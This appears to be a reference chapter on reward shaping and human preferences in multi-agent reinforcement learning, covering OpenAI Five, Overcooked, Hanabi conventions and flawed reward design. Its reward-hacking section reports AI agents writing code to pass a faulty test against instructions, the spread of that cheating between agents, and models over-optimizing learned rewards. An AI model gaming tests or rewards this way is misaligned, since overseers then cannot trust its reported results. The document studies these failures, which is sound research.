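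The designers started $\tau$ at a low value and raised it during training. *Dota Reward Function* (2018), a description that the GitHub user dfarhi posted during the project, explains that heroes learn more easily at first if they receive rewards for their own actions, but later they should take their teammates' situations into account. $\tau$ rose from 0.2 to 0.97 in that version and from 0.3 to 1 in the run that beat the champions.

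Berner and colleagues compared values of $\tau$ in smaller experiments that covered only early training. At first, $\tau = 0$ was best, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. They expected $\tau = 1$ to be best in the end, since it rewards the success of the whole team, but they didn't test this. In a second full-scale run, they raised $\tau$ only to 0.8. The resulting team won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions, so complete sharing was evidently not necessary to reach that level.

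Purely individual rewards worked well at the start of training in Dota but failed badly in Forced Coordination. This is probably because a Dota hero can earn points without much help, by collecting gold, gaining experience and staying alive. Heroes trained this way therefore learn skills that they will later need as a team. The supplier in the kitchen earns no immediate reward for its one important job unless its partner shares the credit. How much reward to share depends on whether each agent's useful actions earn points by themselves.

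OpenAI also tested how much the added rewards mattered. In a one-against-one version of the game, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly than with the full reward and reached a skill rating of 70, against 90 for the best agent with the full reward (OpenAI, 2018). In the five-player game, a team trained only on wins and losses reached a rating of 155, which surprised Berner and colleagues. A scripted opponent had a rating of about 100, and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. The team again learned much more slowly than with the full reward. It was weak at the start of a game but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

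This success doesn't mean that teams can generally do without added rewards. OpenAI Five trained mostly against copies of itself, so every completed game gave it a win and a loss to learn from. Two chefs who have never delivered a soup have no such result. OpenAI also had enormous computing resources, and even with those, learning "ten times more slowly" would have been a serious problem in a ten-month project.

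The reward for OpenAI Five contained errors too. A bug heavily penalized heroes for reaching level 25, and OpenAI discovered it only after the system had started beating amateur teams. The designers had also added a penalty for leaving an assigned part of the map, because the heroes tended to stay together in one group. A later test showed that this penalty helped little.

While looking into another problem, a member of Berner's team set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered version won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues believe training missed this improvement because it helped the agents win but hardly changed the total of the rewards the researchers had designed.

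## Using human preferences to choose between equally good strategies

If several strategies do a task equally well, agents can follow a human preference for one of them without doing the task any worse. This is the strongest case for treating a human preference as an objective, because the choice can matter a great deal to a human partner even though the task reward doesn't distinguish between the strategies. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided that everyone does the same. A car trained only with copies of itself could learn either rule and avoid crashes in training.

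### What a small preference is worth

A *convention* is a shared way of solving a coordination problem like this one. Suppose a task has two conventions, and partners score 10 if they follow the same one and 0 if they don't. People choose the first convention 90% of the time. Two agents that train only with each other will score 10, but they may settle on either convention. With people, an agent that uses the first averages $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and an agent that uses the second averages 1. If training is equally likely to produce either, agents average 5 with people.

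An intrinsic reward of 0.1 for following the first convention makes it worth 10.1 to the agents, while the other is still worth 10. Agents that learn the first convention average 9 with people and lose no task reward with each other.

So small a reward leaves both conventions as Nash equilibria, since an agent whose partner follows the second would get 0.1 instead of 10 by switching alone. The preference therefore has to take effect early. While both agents still choose at random, the first convention is worth 5.1 on average and the second 5, which tips the balance only if luck in the first few attempts doesn't outweigh it. A designer could start with a larger weight and reduce it later. Once both agents follow the first convention, neither gains by leaving it, so the habit can outlast the reward. (Potential-based shaping could also steer early learning, but it would leave the two conventions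 tied.)

The preference becomes expensive if the convention that people expect is worse. Suppose it pays 8 and the other still pays 10:

| Agent's convention | Score with another such agent | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| First (people's usual choice) | 8 | 7.2 |
| Second | 10 | 1 |

Following the preference now loses 2 points whenever two agents work together and gains 6.2 whenever an agent works with a person. The intrinsic reward has to be above 2 to make the first convention better for the agents. If an agent has to use the same convention with everyone, the first is better overall when more than about 24% of its partners are people.

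This assumes that people never change their habits. Suppose instead that one person and one agent work together for 20 rounds, and that a person who starts with the wrong convention switches after a few failures. If people need four rounds or fewer to switch, the second convention earns more reward on average, so a preference that helps with strangers can lower the reward in a long partnership.

### Agents that have only met themselves

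This problem arises in the kitchens that Carroll and colleagues built. In Coordination Ring, both cooks walk around a central counter, and agents trained with copies of themselves usually relied on both cooks going around in the same direction for a given part of the job. People had no fixed direction, and the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way. A built-in preference for clockwise movement would not have solved this, because people had no single convention for it to match.

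Carroll and colleagues instead trained agents with a simulated human. They recorded about 16 games per kitchen, each played by a pair of people, and trained networks to copy the players, a technique called behaviour cloning. They used one clone as a training partner and another, made from different recordings, as a test partner. Agents trained with a clone played much better with the test clone than agents trained with copies of themselves.

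The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents trained with the clone again scored significantly higher than self-trained ones ($p = 0.01$). They led in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the self-trained agents' habits, which the clone could not do. If so, rigid agents perform better with people than tests with clones suggest.

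Performance can drop even more in tests with other agents as partners. In *NestRL* (2026), agents that had trained together succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with unfamiliar ones. The paper's training methods reduced the drop from about 81 percentage points to between 5 and 28.

### Telling the agents, and telling the people

A designer who knows which convention people expect can state it in words. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, first tried this in a small game with five balls, each worth +1 or −1. Alice sees the values and calls out a number. Bob, who can't see them, picks a ball or ends the game, and any ball he picks is worth −1 from then on. The natural convention is for Bob to pick the ball Alice names and to stop when she repeats a number. Any other code works just as well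 if both players know it, and ordinary Q-learning produced arbitrary codes that scored perfectly. When Bob had the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten training runs produced the natural convention.

To use the instruction, a language model first estimates how well each action fits it in the current situation, as a probability $p_{\text{LLM}}$. The agent then normally chooses the action with the largest value of

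$$Q(h, a) + \lambda \ln p_{\text{LLM}}(a)$$

The preference affects which action the agent picks, but the Q-values still estimate only the task reward. The preference is therefore not strictly an intrinsic reward, though Hu and Sadigh note that one could add a similar term to the reward.

They also tested the method in Hanabi, where a hint identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Experienced players often use colour hints to mean "play this card" and rank hints to mean "keep this card", but the reverse works equally well. The researchers trained agents with an instruction for each convention and gave them a bonus for each action that fitted it. The bonus fell from 0.15 at the start of training to about 0.01 by the end, compared with 1 point for a successfully played card. The instructed agents scored 23.78 and 23.92 out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves, against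 23.96 without an instruction, so the preference barely lowered the score, as in the first version of the example.

Ten people then played with the agents:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person not told the instruction | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person told the instruction | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

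Training the agent to follow a human convention did not help by itself. With so few games, the difference between 9.8 and 7.8 could be due to chance, but the rise to 18.7 is large. Since both conventions are common, a person had no reason to expect the one the agent used. The instruction helped because it let the researchers describe the agent's strategy to its partner in a few sentences.

Players who make three mistakes lose the game and score zero. Without the lost games, the averages are 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8, so nearly all the benefit came from avoiding the misunderstandings that end a game.

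The preference also had to be present during training. When Hu and Sadigh added the colour instruction to a finished agent, its score with a colour-instructed agent rose only from 21.86 to 22.04. However, the method tolerated some errors in the language model's judgements. Reversing 10 to 15% of them at random did not noticeably change how well the trained agents coordinated with agents trained on correct judgements.

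A more recent experiment with people suggests that a human-like style is not enough either. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns describing abstract figures so that the other could pick them out of a grid of ten. Over 50 rounds, pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% accuracy and shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 models improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions were nearly 60 words long and mostly about geometry, where people would write something like "the ice skater". Pairs of one person and one model started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

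Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use short descriptions based on analogies. Pairs of models still did very well, so the preference again hurt their performance little. Mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but remained well behind pairs of people. These models adapted within a conversation instead of training on a reward, and newer models may do better. Still, the result suggests that agents can copy the visible form of a human convention without interpreting things as people do.

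### Partners with tastes of their own

People sometimes prefer a strategy that earns fewer points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an Overcooked kitchen where onions are close to the pots and tomatoes are far away. Onion soup and tomato soup both earn points, but onion soup is quicker to make. Agents trained on the task reward all made onion soup, so an agent that trained with them never practiced with a cook who fetched tomatoes. When paired with such a cook, it put onions in the tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

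Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) gives each training partner its own preferences by drawing random weights for events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The partner learns to maximize the resulting hidden reward, while its teammate maximizes the task reward. HSP keeps the partners that behave most differently and adds an equal number trained on the task reward, for a total of 36. A final agent then trains with all of them.

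That final agent learns from the task reward alone. It has no preference for tomatoes, but it learns to go along with a partner who prefers them because a finished tomato soup earns more reward than a spoiled one. The human-like preference is part of the partners' objective, while the agent treats it as part of the environment. This avoids the drawback in the second version of the example, since the agent can make onion soup with one partner and tomato soup with another.

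HSP's advantage depends heavily on who plays the partner:

- With cloned human players in three onion-only kitchens, HSP did somewhat better than the alternatives in one (300 against 292 at most, in one of the two positions) and about as well as the best of them in the others.
- With a script that did nothing but put tomatoes in pots, HSP scored 277.9 and the alternatives between 15.6 and 23.3.
- With real people, 60 volunteers split between five kitchens, HSP made 0.21 wrong placements per game in the tomato kitchen, against 0.37 to 0.41. In a kitchen with several recipes and three pots, it scored 382.5, against 323.5 for the best alternative.

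The twelvefold advantage was measured with a partner the researchers scripted to have an extreme preference, so the 18% advantage with people in the three-pot kitchen is a better guide to what HSP adds in practice. HSP didn't noticeably lower scores for people with ordinary tastes, since those who preferred onions scored 340 with HSP and between 325 and 344 with the other agents. Volunteers who played without trying to score highly also preferred HSP by a clear margin.

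Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing can be explained by some hidden reward. The proof doesn't cover people who change their approach as they get to know the agent. In practice, the method is also limited to preferences about events the designers list.

### A reward computed from a partner's behaviour

Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024), in *BCR-DRL*, try to make an agent responsive to a human partner through its intrinsic reward. The reward has two parts:

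$$r^{\text{self}} = \lambda_1 \left| \ln \pi(a \mid o) \right|, \qquad r^{\text{human}} = \lambda_2 \left| \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi(\tilde a \mid \tilde o)} \right|$$

$\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability the agent gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. The first part gives less likely actions a larger reward. Before weighting, an action with a probability of 10% gets 2.3, while one with a probability of 70% gets 0.36. The average of this part over the agent's choices is the entropy of its policy, a standard measure of how random the policy is.

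For the second part, the system works out what the agent would have observed, $\tilde o$, if the human alone had acted, and which action $\tilde a$ the agent would then have taken. If the agent's actual choice had a probability of 0.6 and the hypothetical one 0.2, the reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ before weighting. The formula therefore rewards a difference between the two probabilities, whether or not the person would like what the agent did, and it contains no information about which convention the person expects.

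In two of the three kitchens, $\lambda_1$ was 1 and $\lambda_2$ was 0.02. The system also adjusts further weights during training to balance both intrinsic rewards against the task reward. Both intrinsic rewards drop to zero after 100 to 300 rounds of training, depending on the kitchen, so they serve as guidance rather than as an objective.

The BCR-DRL agents scored about 20% more than the clone-trained agents of Carroll and colleagues in a cramped kitchen. In a second kitchen, they levelled off after about 130 rounds of training instead of 210, and in Coordination Ring they gained little. All the "humans" in these tests were simulated, by clones in the kitchens and by a randomly moving partner in an additional exploration task. The researchers removed both intrinsic rewards together but not the human part alone. That part's coefficient was 50 times smaller than the other's, so it may have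 contributed little, and the gain may come mainly from more varied exploration.

### Adapting without human preferences

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that agents trained in many different kitchens might develop more general habits and no longer need human data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues pursued this idea in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). They trained several agents, each with copies of itself, in randomly generated kitchens, then trained a final agent with all of them and their earlier, less skilled versions. The final agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires some ability to predict its partner.

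Training in varied surroundings was not enough by itself. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, an agent that had trained in varied surroundings but only with itself scored about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners.

In the Overcooked test, 73 people each played with six types of agent in random order, in two kitchens that the new agent had never seen. The new agent had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable. This shows that an agent can coordinate well with people without anyone specifying what they prefer. However, the test included no agent trained with human clones or hidden preferences, so it can't show whether variety works better than those methods. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents trained alongside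 deliberately flawed partners. The agents coordinated well, but they generally scored lower with people than with other agents.

Adaptation most clearly helps where people don't agree on one convention. In the user study of *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), again in Coordination Ring, the convention from ordinary self-play was the most likely match in only half of the situations where conventions differ. In the two-convention example, if people chose each convention half the time, an agent with a fixed preference would average 5 either way. It could do better only by finding out which convention its partner was using.

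### Fitting one group and failing another

An agent fitted to one group's habits may coordinate worse with another group. Suppose a second group in the original example chooses the first convention only 20% of the time. The built-in preference raised the agents' average score from 5 to 9 with the first group, but agents with that preference average only 2 with the second, while agents that settled on a convention at random still average 5.

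Hanabi research is especially prone to this problem. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built simulated human players because tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. The two-player versions learned from 101,096 games, all played on one website and based on a system of conventions that its community teaches. Players combine these conventions in different ways, so the data contain some variety. But a high score on this benchmark is evidence only that an agent coordinates with imitations of that community, not with people in general.

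Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, measured how much such conventions matter in games from the same website. Sometimes a player receives a colour hint about one card and immediately plays a different card that they have had no hint about. Based only on what the rules guarantee, that play should fail 69.6% of the time, but it failed 5.7% of the time because the community teaches players to read a hidden message into the hint. An agent that learned this habit and then played with someone who gives hints only for their literal meaning would presumably fail at roughly the higher rate. At that rate, three such plays would produce about two of the three mistakes that end a game.

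Games with cloned players may not reveal this kind of clash. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones trained on the community's games kept the conventions that people share with trained agents but lost those specific to people. An agent could therefore do well with the clones without learning what the real players do or what would baffle players from elsewhere.

The measured failures with unfamiliar partners, such as the drop to 18.75%, come from agents fitted to other agents. None of the experiments described here fitted an agent to one group of people and tested it with another. A direct test could pair people who learned Hanabi at home with agents trained on this community's games and, for comparison, with agents trained on no human data.

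## What can go wrong when designers' preferences become agents' goals

Fitting agents to one group's habits is only one way in which human preferences in a reward can cause trouble. The general argument for concern has five premises:

1. The added reward records what its designers believe or like, which can differ from what the task or its users need.
2. It still influences the agents' behaviour after training.
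3. Stronger optimization finds the cases where the reward and the designers' intention part.
4. Teammates learn from the same reward and adapt to one another, so an error spreads and is hard to unlearn.
5. The score that researchers watch during training may not reveal the problem.

### What designers actually write down

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent for a simple task. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The participants chose a learning algorithm and set a reward for each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty,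 only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

Every available algorithm could learn directly from the score, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward. The researchers calculated the best policy under each submitted reward. When food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were as far apart as possible, so 53% of these experts had written a reward that did not describe the task.

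The main cause was that 83% of the participants ranked the conditions from worst to best and assigned rewards in that order, but an agent maximizes the total reward over time. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards was to stay at the water and keep drinking.

To see why, suppose the food is nine steps away. An agent that gets there before it is thirsty can eat for about ten steps, earning 0.7 more per step than it would at the water, for a gain of 7. It must then walk back hungry and thirsty for nine steps, earning 1.3 less per step, for a loss of 11.7. If the food were three steps away, the loss on the walk back would be 3.9 and the trip could yield a net gain. A designer who tests the reward only on an easy layout may never notice the mistake.

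The rewards also depended on arbitrary details of the training setup. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 possible rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the task. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where identical rankings would give 1). Of the 22 participants whose rewards the researchers could check for this problem, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

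An hour with a toy problem may be a poor model of professional work. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether a better tool helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them also saw a score for how well their current weights agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Agents trained on these six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.042$), but the groups were tiny. The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, as it would if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did.

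The tool helps designers express a preference correctly, but it doesn't check whether the preference is good, and the "expert" here was one of the researchers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would instead have the agent treat the designed reward as evidence about the real goal and act cautiously in situations the designer probably never considered. Some rewards failed only in the harder layouts, which Booth and colleagues see as support for this approach.

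A preference that departs from the task reward can also improve performance on the task. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people may put safety above performance. The researchers trained a simulated off-road robot on the task reward plus $\lambda$ times a reward learned from 350 human comparisons. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, up from 67.5% with the task reward alone, and it didn't take longer routes. People's preference for wide clearance around obstacles evidently helped with the task too, though the study tested only one robot in four scenes.

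### Does the preference outlast training?

Agents no longer receive a reward after training, so a designer's preference still affects their behavior only to the extent that it changed their policy. A reward with a constant weight, as in *GARDEN*, influences the policy until the last update. So does a learned reward that replaces the task reward, as in MAGPIE.

The best objection is that designers can fade the reward to zero or use potential-based shaping, but even then a habit can outlast the reward that started it, as with the two conventions. Designers' preferences therefore do become agents' goals under many methods, but this is a concern only when the preference was wrong or was meant only as guidance.

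### Pushing an imperfect reward too hard

A learned reward is most reliable for behaviour similar to what its evaluators saw. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), early in training a higher learned reward usually means better behaviour, but strong optimization then pushes the agent towards behaviour that the evaluators' data barely covered. Researchers call the result over-optimization or reward hacking.

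*Cooper* (2025) trained a language model to solve maths problems using a fixed reward model. After about 120 training steps, the model's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy on test problems fell from 58% to below 52%. When the researchers kept updating the reward model during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The updates prevented the collapse but barely raised peak accuracy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model reduces overoptimisation, but that the improvement levels off after about three rounds and never eliminates the problem.

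Adding two rewards together can cause a similar decline. In an example in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), the true goal puts 90% of the weight on a primary reward and 10% on an auxiliary one, but training treats the two alike. The agent first learns an action with a true value of 0.83, then drifts towards an easier one worth 0.19. In these experiments, the correctness reward was never the easier one. Designers add an intrinsic reward because the task reward is hard to earn, so the intrinsic reward is usually the easier one too.

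The evidence from teams is thinner. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of language models with the same centralized critic, first on the true reward and then on a reward learned from comparisons. The first row of the table gives a quality score and the others the percentage of solutions that pass:

| Task | No training | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing posts | 22.9 | 95.2 | 23.9 |
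| Writing code | 50.0 | 75.2 | 46.5 |
| Calling software functions | 12.8 | 53.4 | 7.2 |
| Planning trips | 66.2 | 84.3 | 37.5 |

On three of the four tasks, agents trained on the learned reward ended up performing worse than untrained agents. Final scores alone can't show whether this was over-optimization, in which the true score rises and then falls while the learned reward keeps climbing. The critic's errors may also have contributed, since Liu and colleagues' method without a critic did much better with learned rewards. Their labels came from error-free scoring functions, so a reward learned from people could have further flaws for the agents to exploit.

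This premise faces a good theoretical objection. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward "hackable" if it ranks even one pair of policies the wrong way round, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites their proof that, trivial cases aside, every imperfect proxy is hackable. But as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a reward is hackable doesn't tell us whether the policy agents actually learn is good, bad or disastrous. For example, a reward that ranks serving nine soups above serving ten is hackable, but a team trained on it would still serve soup.

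Designers can also limit how far the agents go. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider an agent that starts from a trusted reference policy, under which the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$. Let $G$ be the agent's gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, and let $D$ measure how much its mix of situations and actions differs from that policy's. With both rewards in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

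$$rG - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{D - G^2}$$

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and $G = 1$. If $D = 2$, the true gain is at least $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, so the agent has improved. If $D = 5$, the bound is $0.8 - 1.2 = -0.4$, so the agent could have gotten worse despite the same proxy gain. Optimizing this bound therefore favors small changes. In five test environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those of an earlier method that also kept the agent near a reference policy.

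The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes reaches. This is a problem when rewards are sparse, because if the reference team has never delivered a soup, the guarantee doesn't cover any team that does. Staying close to known behaviour protects agents from a bad reward, but it also prevents the exploration the reward was supposed to encourage.

### How an error spreads through a team

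When teammates learn from the same faulty reward, each also learns to rely on the others' mistakes. Suppose a badly chosen bonus has led five agents to settle on a routine worth 8, while a routine worth 10 works only if all five use it at once. If each agent independently tries the better routine in 5% of attempts, all five will try it together about once in 3.2 million attempts, whereas a lone agent would try it once in 20. In tasks where agents can improve one at a time, a team may correct such an error fairly easily.

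The closest experimental evidence on whether reward hacking spreads between agents comes from language models that weren't learning from rewards. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave them programming problems that included a faulty test. Agents could pass that test only by writing code specifically for it, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

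Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated as well. Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

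These models had fixed weights, so they copied what they read instead of learning from a shaped reward. An "accepted" label resembles a bonus because both mark behaviour as approved, but a bonus changes the policy itself. The experiments therefore can't show whether training with a bonus would make errors spread more or less.

The results are also mixed on whether such errors are hard to unlearn. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

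Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating. In one experiment, the number of cheaters fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second. Warnings worked much less well once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then still cheated after a warning. The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

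### Scores that hide the problem

The maths model in *Cooper* earned its highest training reward just as its accuracy collapsed, and the Overcooked teams that delivered one-onion soups earned bonuses for them. Judged by training reward alone, these systems would have seemed to be doing well. Tests of individual agents can also mislead. In Vaid's results, the model that cheated 7% of the time alone cheated 94% of the time with other agents.

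Measuring the task return separately, as most of the experiments on teams do, exposes any error that makes the team worse at the task, but not errors about matters the task return leaves out. In experiments by Nayak and colleagues, one robot was trained with a reward fitted only to people's choices and had a success rate of 65.0%. A second robot, trained with a reward for which people also gave reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance", had a rate of 68.3%. Although these rates were nearly equal, three annotators in blind comparisons chose the first robot's routes 23% of the time and the second robot's 67% of the time.

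### Where the safeguards break the argument

Three common safeguards undermine different premises:

| Premise | Potential-based shaping | Small $\lambda$ | Selection by task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward differs from what is needed | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| It influences behaviour after training | Fails, except in the choice between equilibria | Holds only for cheap preferences | Holds |
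| Stronger optimization exposes the difference | Fails | Holds within a limit | Holds, but selection can reject the damaged teams |
| Errors spread and persist | Holds for poor equilibria | Holds for poor equilibria | Holds if every candidate has the error |
| The score hides the problem | Fails | Mostly fails | Fails for errors that lower task return |

Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's discounted return by the same constant, so stronger optimization brings the team closer to what the task rewards, and a rising score reflects improvement on the task.

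A small $\lambda$ limits how much task return a team can sacrifice for intrinsic reward. Suppose the team's intrinsic reward lies between 0 and $b$ at each step of a $T$-step episode. Ignoring discounting, a team that maximizes the combined reward can give up at most $\lambda b T$ points of task return, because that is the most the intrinsic term can add. With $\lambda = 0.01$, $b = 1$ and $T = 400$, the limit is 4 points, or a fifth of a soup in Overcooked. But this limit applies to fully optimized teams. Before the first success, the intrinsic reward is the only signal, so even a small weight can determine which habits the agents form.

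*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* uses task return to select between finished candidates. This selection discards rewards that have made a team worse at the task, but it can't distinguish between candidates that all score zero or identify the safer of two teams with equal returns. None of the three safeguards protects against a mistake in the task reward itself.

### When some labels are wrong

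The safeguards leave the reward unchanged, but another approach is to make it more accurate. Learned rewards depend on preference labels, some of which may be careless or malicious. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study what a team can learn from a fixed set of comparisons, each with one label per agent, when an attacker has arbitrarily altered a share $\epsilon$ of the records. The share can be anything below one half, but the method needs an upper limit on it. The theory also assumes that each agent's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

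The Nash gap measures the damage as the total that agents could gain if each changed its own policy while the others kept theirs. If the data cover every relevant kind of behaviour well, the upper bound on this gap grows almost in proportion to $\epsilon$, the fraction of the data that is corrupted. If the data cover only one equilibrium and the unilateral deviations from it, the bound grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With 1% corruption, $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is 0.1, ten times as large as $\epsilon$. Another part of the bound shrinks as the dataset grows, but the part caused by corruption doesn't, so collecting more labels of the same quality won't remove it.

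Both methods with these guarantees need an intractable amount of computation. The one for well-covered data evaluates every joint policy, and even the two-agent, three-step example at the start of this reference had 2.8 trillion of them. A third method runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential, but it finds only a weaker solution called a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, the agents follow joint recommendations drawn at random, and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations.

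The bounds are also very loose. With the weaker coverage, for $n$ agents, $H$ steps and $d$ features, the corruption term grows with

$$n \, H^{5/2} \, d^{3/4} \sqrt{\epsilon}$$

For two agents, 20 steps, one feature and 1% corruption, this is about 358 before any constants. With rewards between −1 and 1 per step, the two agents could gain at most 80 in total. The result shows how errors scale, but it gives no useful guarantee for a particular team.

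Muslimani and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive defence, a training loss that limits how much any one label can affect the reward. They prove that, in a limiting case, wrong labels don't change which reward is best, as long as each comparison's label is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof covers random errors but not an attacker who targets a few important comparisons, and they tested the loss only on single agents.

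### Whose preferences count?

Methods for handling wrong labels assume that a right label exists. Nika and colleagues estimate rewards with a "trimmed" fit, which leaves out the records that fit worst. These could include records from an honest evaluator with unusual tastes, which could look much like corrupted ones. When evaluators disagree, somebody has to decide how to combine their preferences, and that decision can go unnoticed when it is built into a formula.

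Suppose three experts compare strategies X and Y, and the system fits a Bradley-Terry reward to each expert's labels, then adds up the rewards, as Mu and colleagues do with one expert per agent. The first expert prefers X 99% of the time, so X leads by $\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$. The other two prefer Y 73% of the time, which puts X behind by $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1.0$ for each of them. The total is

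$$4.6 - 1.0 - 1.0 = 2.6$$

X wins, although two of the three experts prefer Y, because the Bradley-Terry model turns consistent labels into large differences in reward. The most consistent expert therefore has the most influence. Labels may be consistent because the expert feels strongly, or because they come from a simple rule or a script. A script whose labels are always consistent would keep gaining influence until something in the training procedure stopped it.

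Pooling all the labels in one model doesn't help here. If each of the three experts labels the pair 100 times, X wins 99, 27 and 27 of their comparisons, or 51% of the total.

One possible fix is to normalize each expert's rewards to the same scale. If X and Y are the only options, the difference between them becomes +1 for the first expert and −1 for each of the other two, so Y wins by 1. But the result can change when the experts judge other things. Suppose the second and third experts also compare a strategy that causes collisions with one that doesn't, and their rewards for the two differ by 4. If the system divides each expert's rewards by that expert's largest difference, the first expert still contributes +1 to the choice between X and Y, but the others contribute only −0.25 each, so X wins by 0.5. The second and third experts have less influence on that choice because they also care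 about collisions.

Another reply is to let each expert cast one vote per comparison. Y then wins by two to one, whatever the experts' other opinions. But voting ignores how much each expert has at stake, which would matter if the first expert had to work beside the robots. Voting can also produce a cycle. If one expert ranks three strategies A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can match all three results, because it would have to give A a higher number than itself.

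Normalization and voting each rest on a view of fairness, and both leave out anyone who wasn't asked. The expert in the lunar lander study was one of its authors, and scripts supplied the labels in MAGPIE's experiments. A warehouse that trained its robots this way could satisfy every evaluator while ignoring the people who share the floor with the robots.

### Can plain language replace reward engineering?

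Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that designers will soon stop writing numerical rewards for teams of agents by hand. Instead, people would state objectives in ordinary language, and a language model would turn these into reward code and revise the code based on how the agents behave. Su and colleagues expect this approach to preserve more of what people mean, adapt when agents find loopholes, and let non-specialists review the objectives.

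Their main evidence is EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote rewards from a task description and the simulator's code. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robotics tasks. This is a serious answer to the errors in the food-and-water experiment, because a language model that can test its rewards may well detect that the penalty for walking home thirsty exceeds the reward for a meal.

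EUREKA trained single agents, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations with teams were few and small. *GARDEN*, which appeared nine months later, is a stronger example for teams. Its language model inspects code, training records and behaviour, and produces one reward that also works in related team scenarios not used during development.

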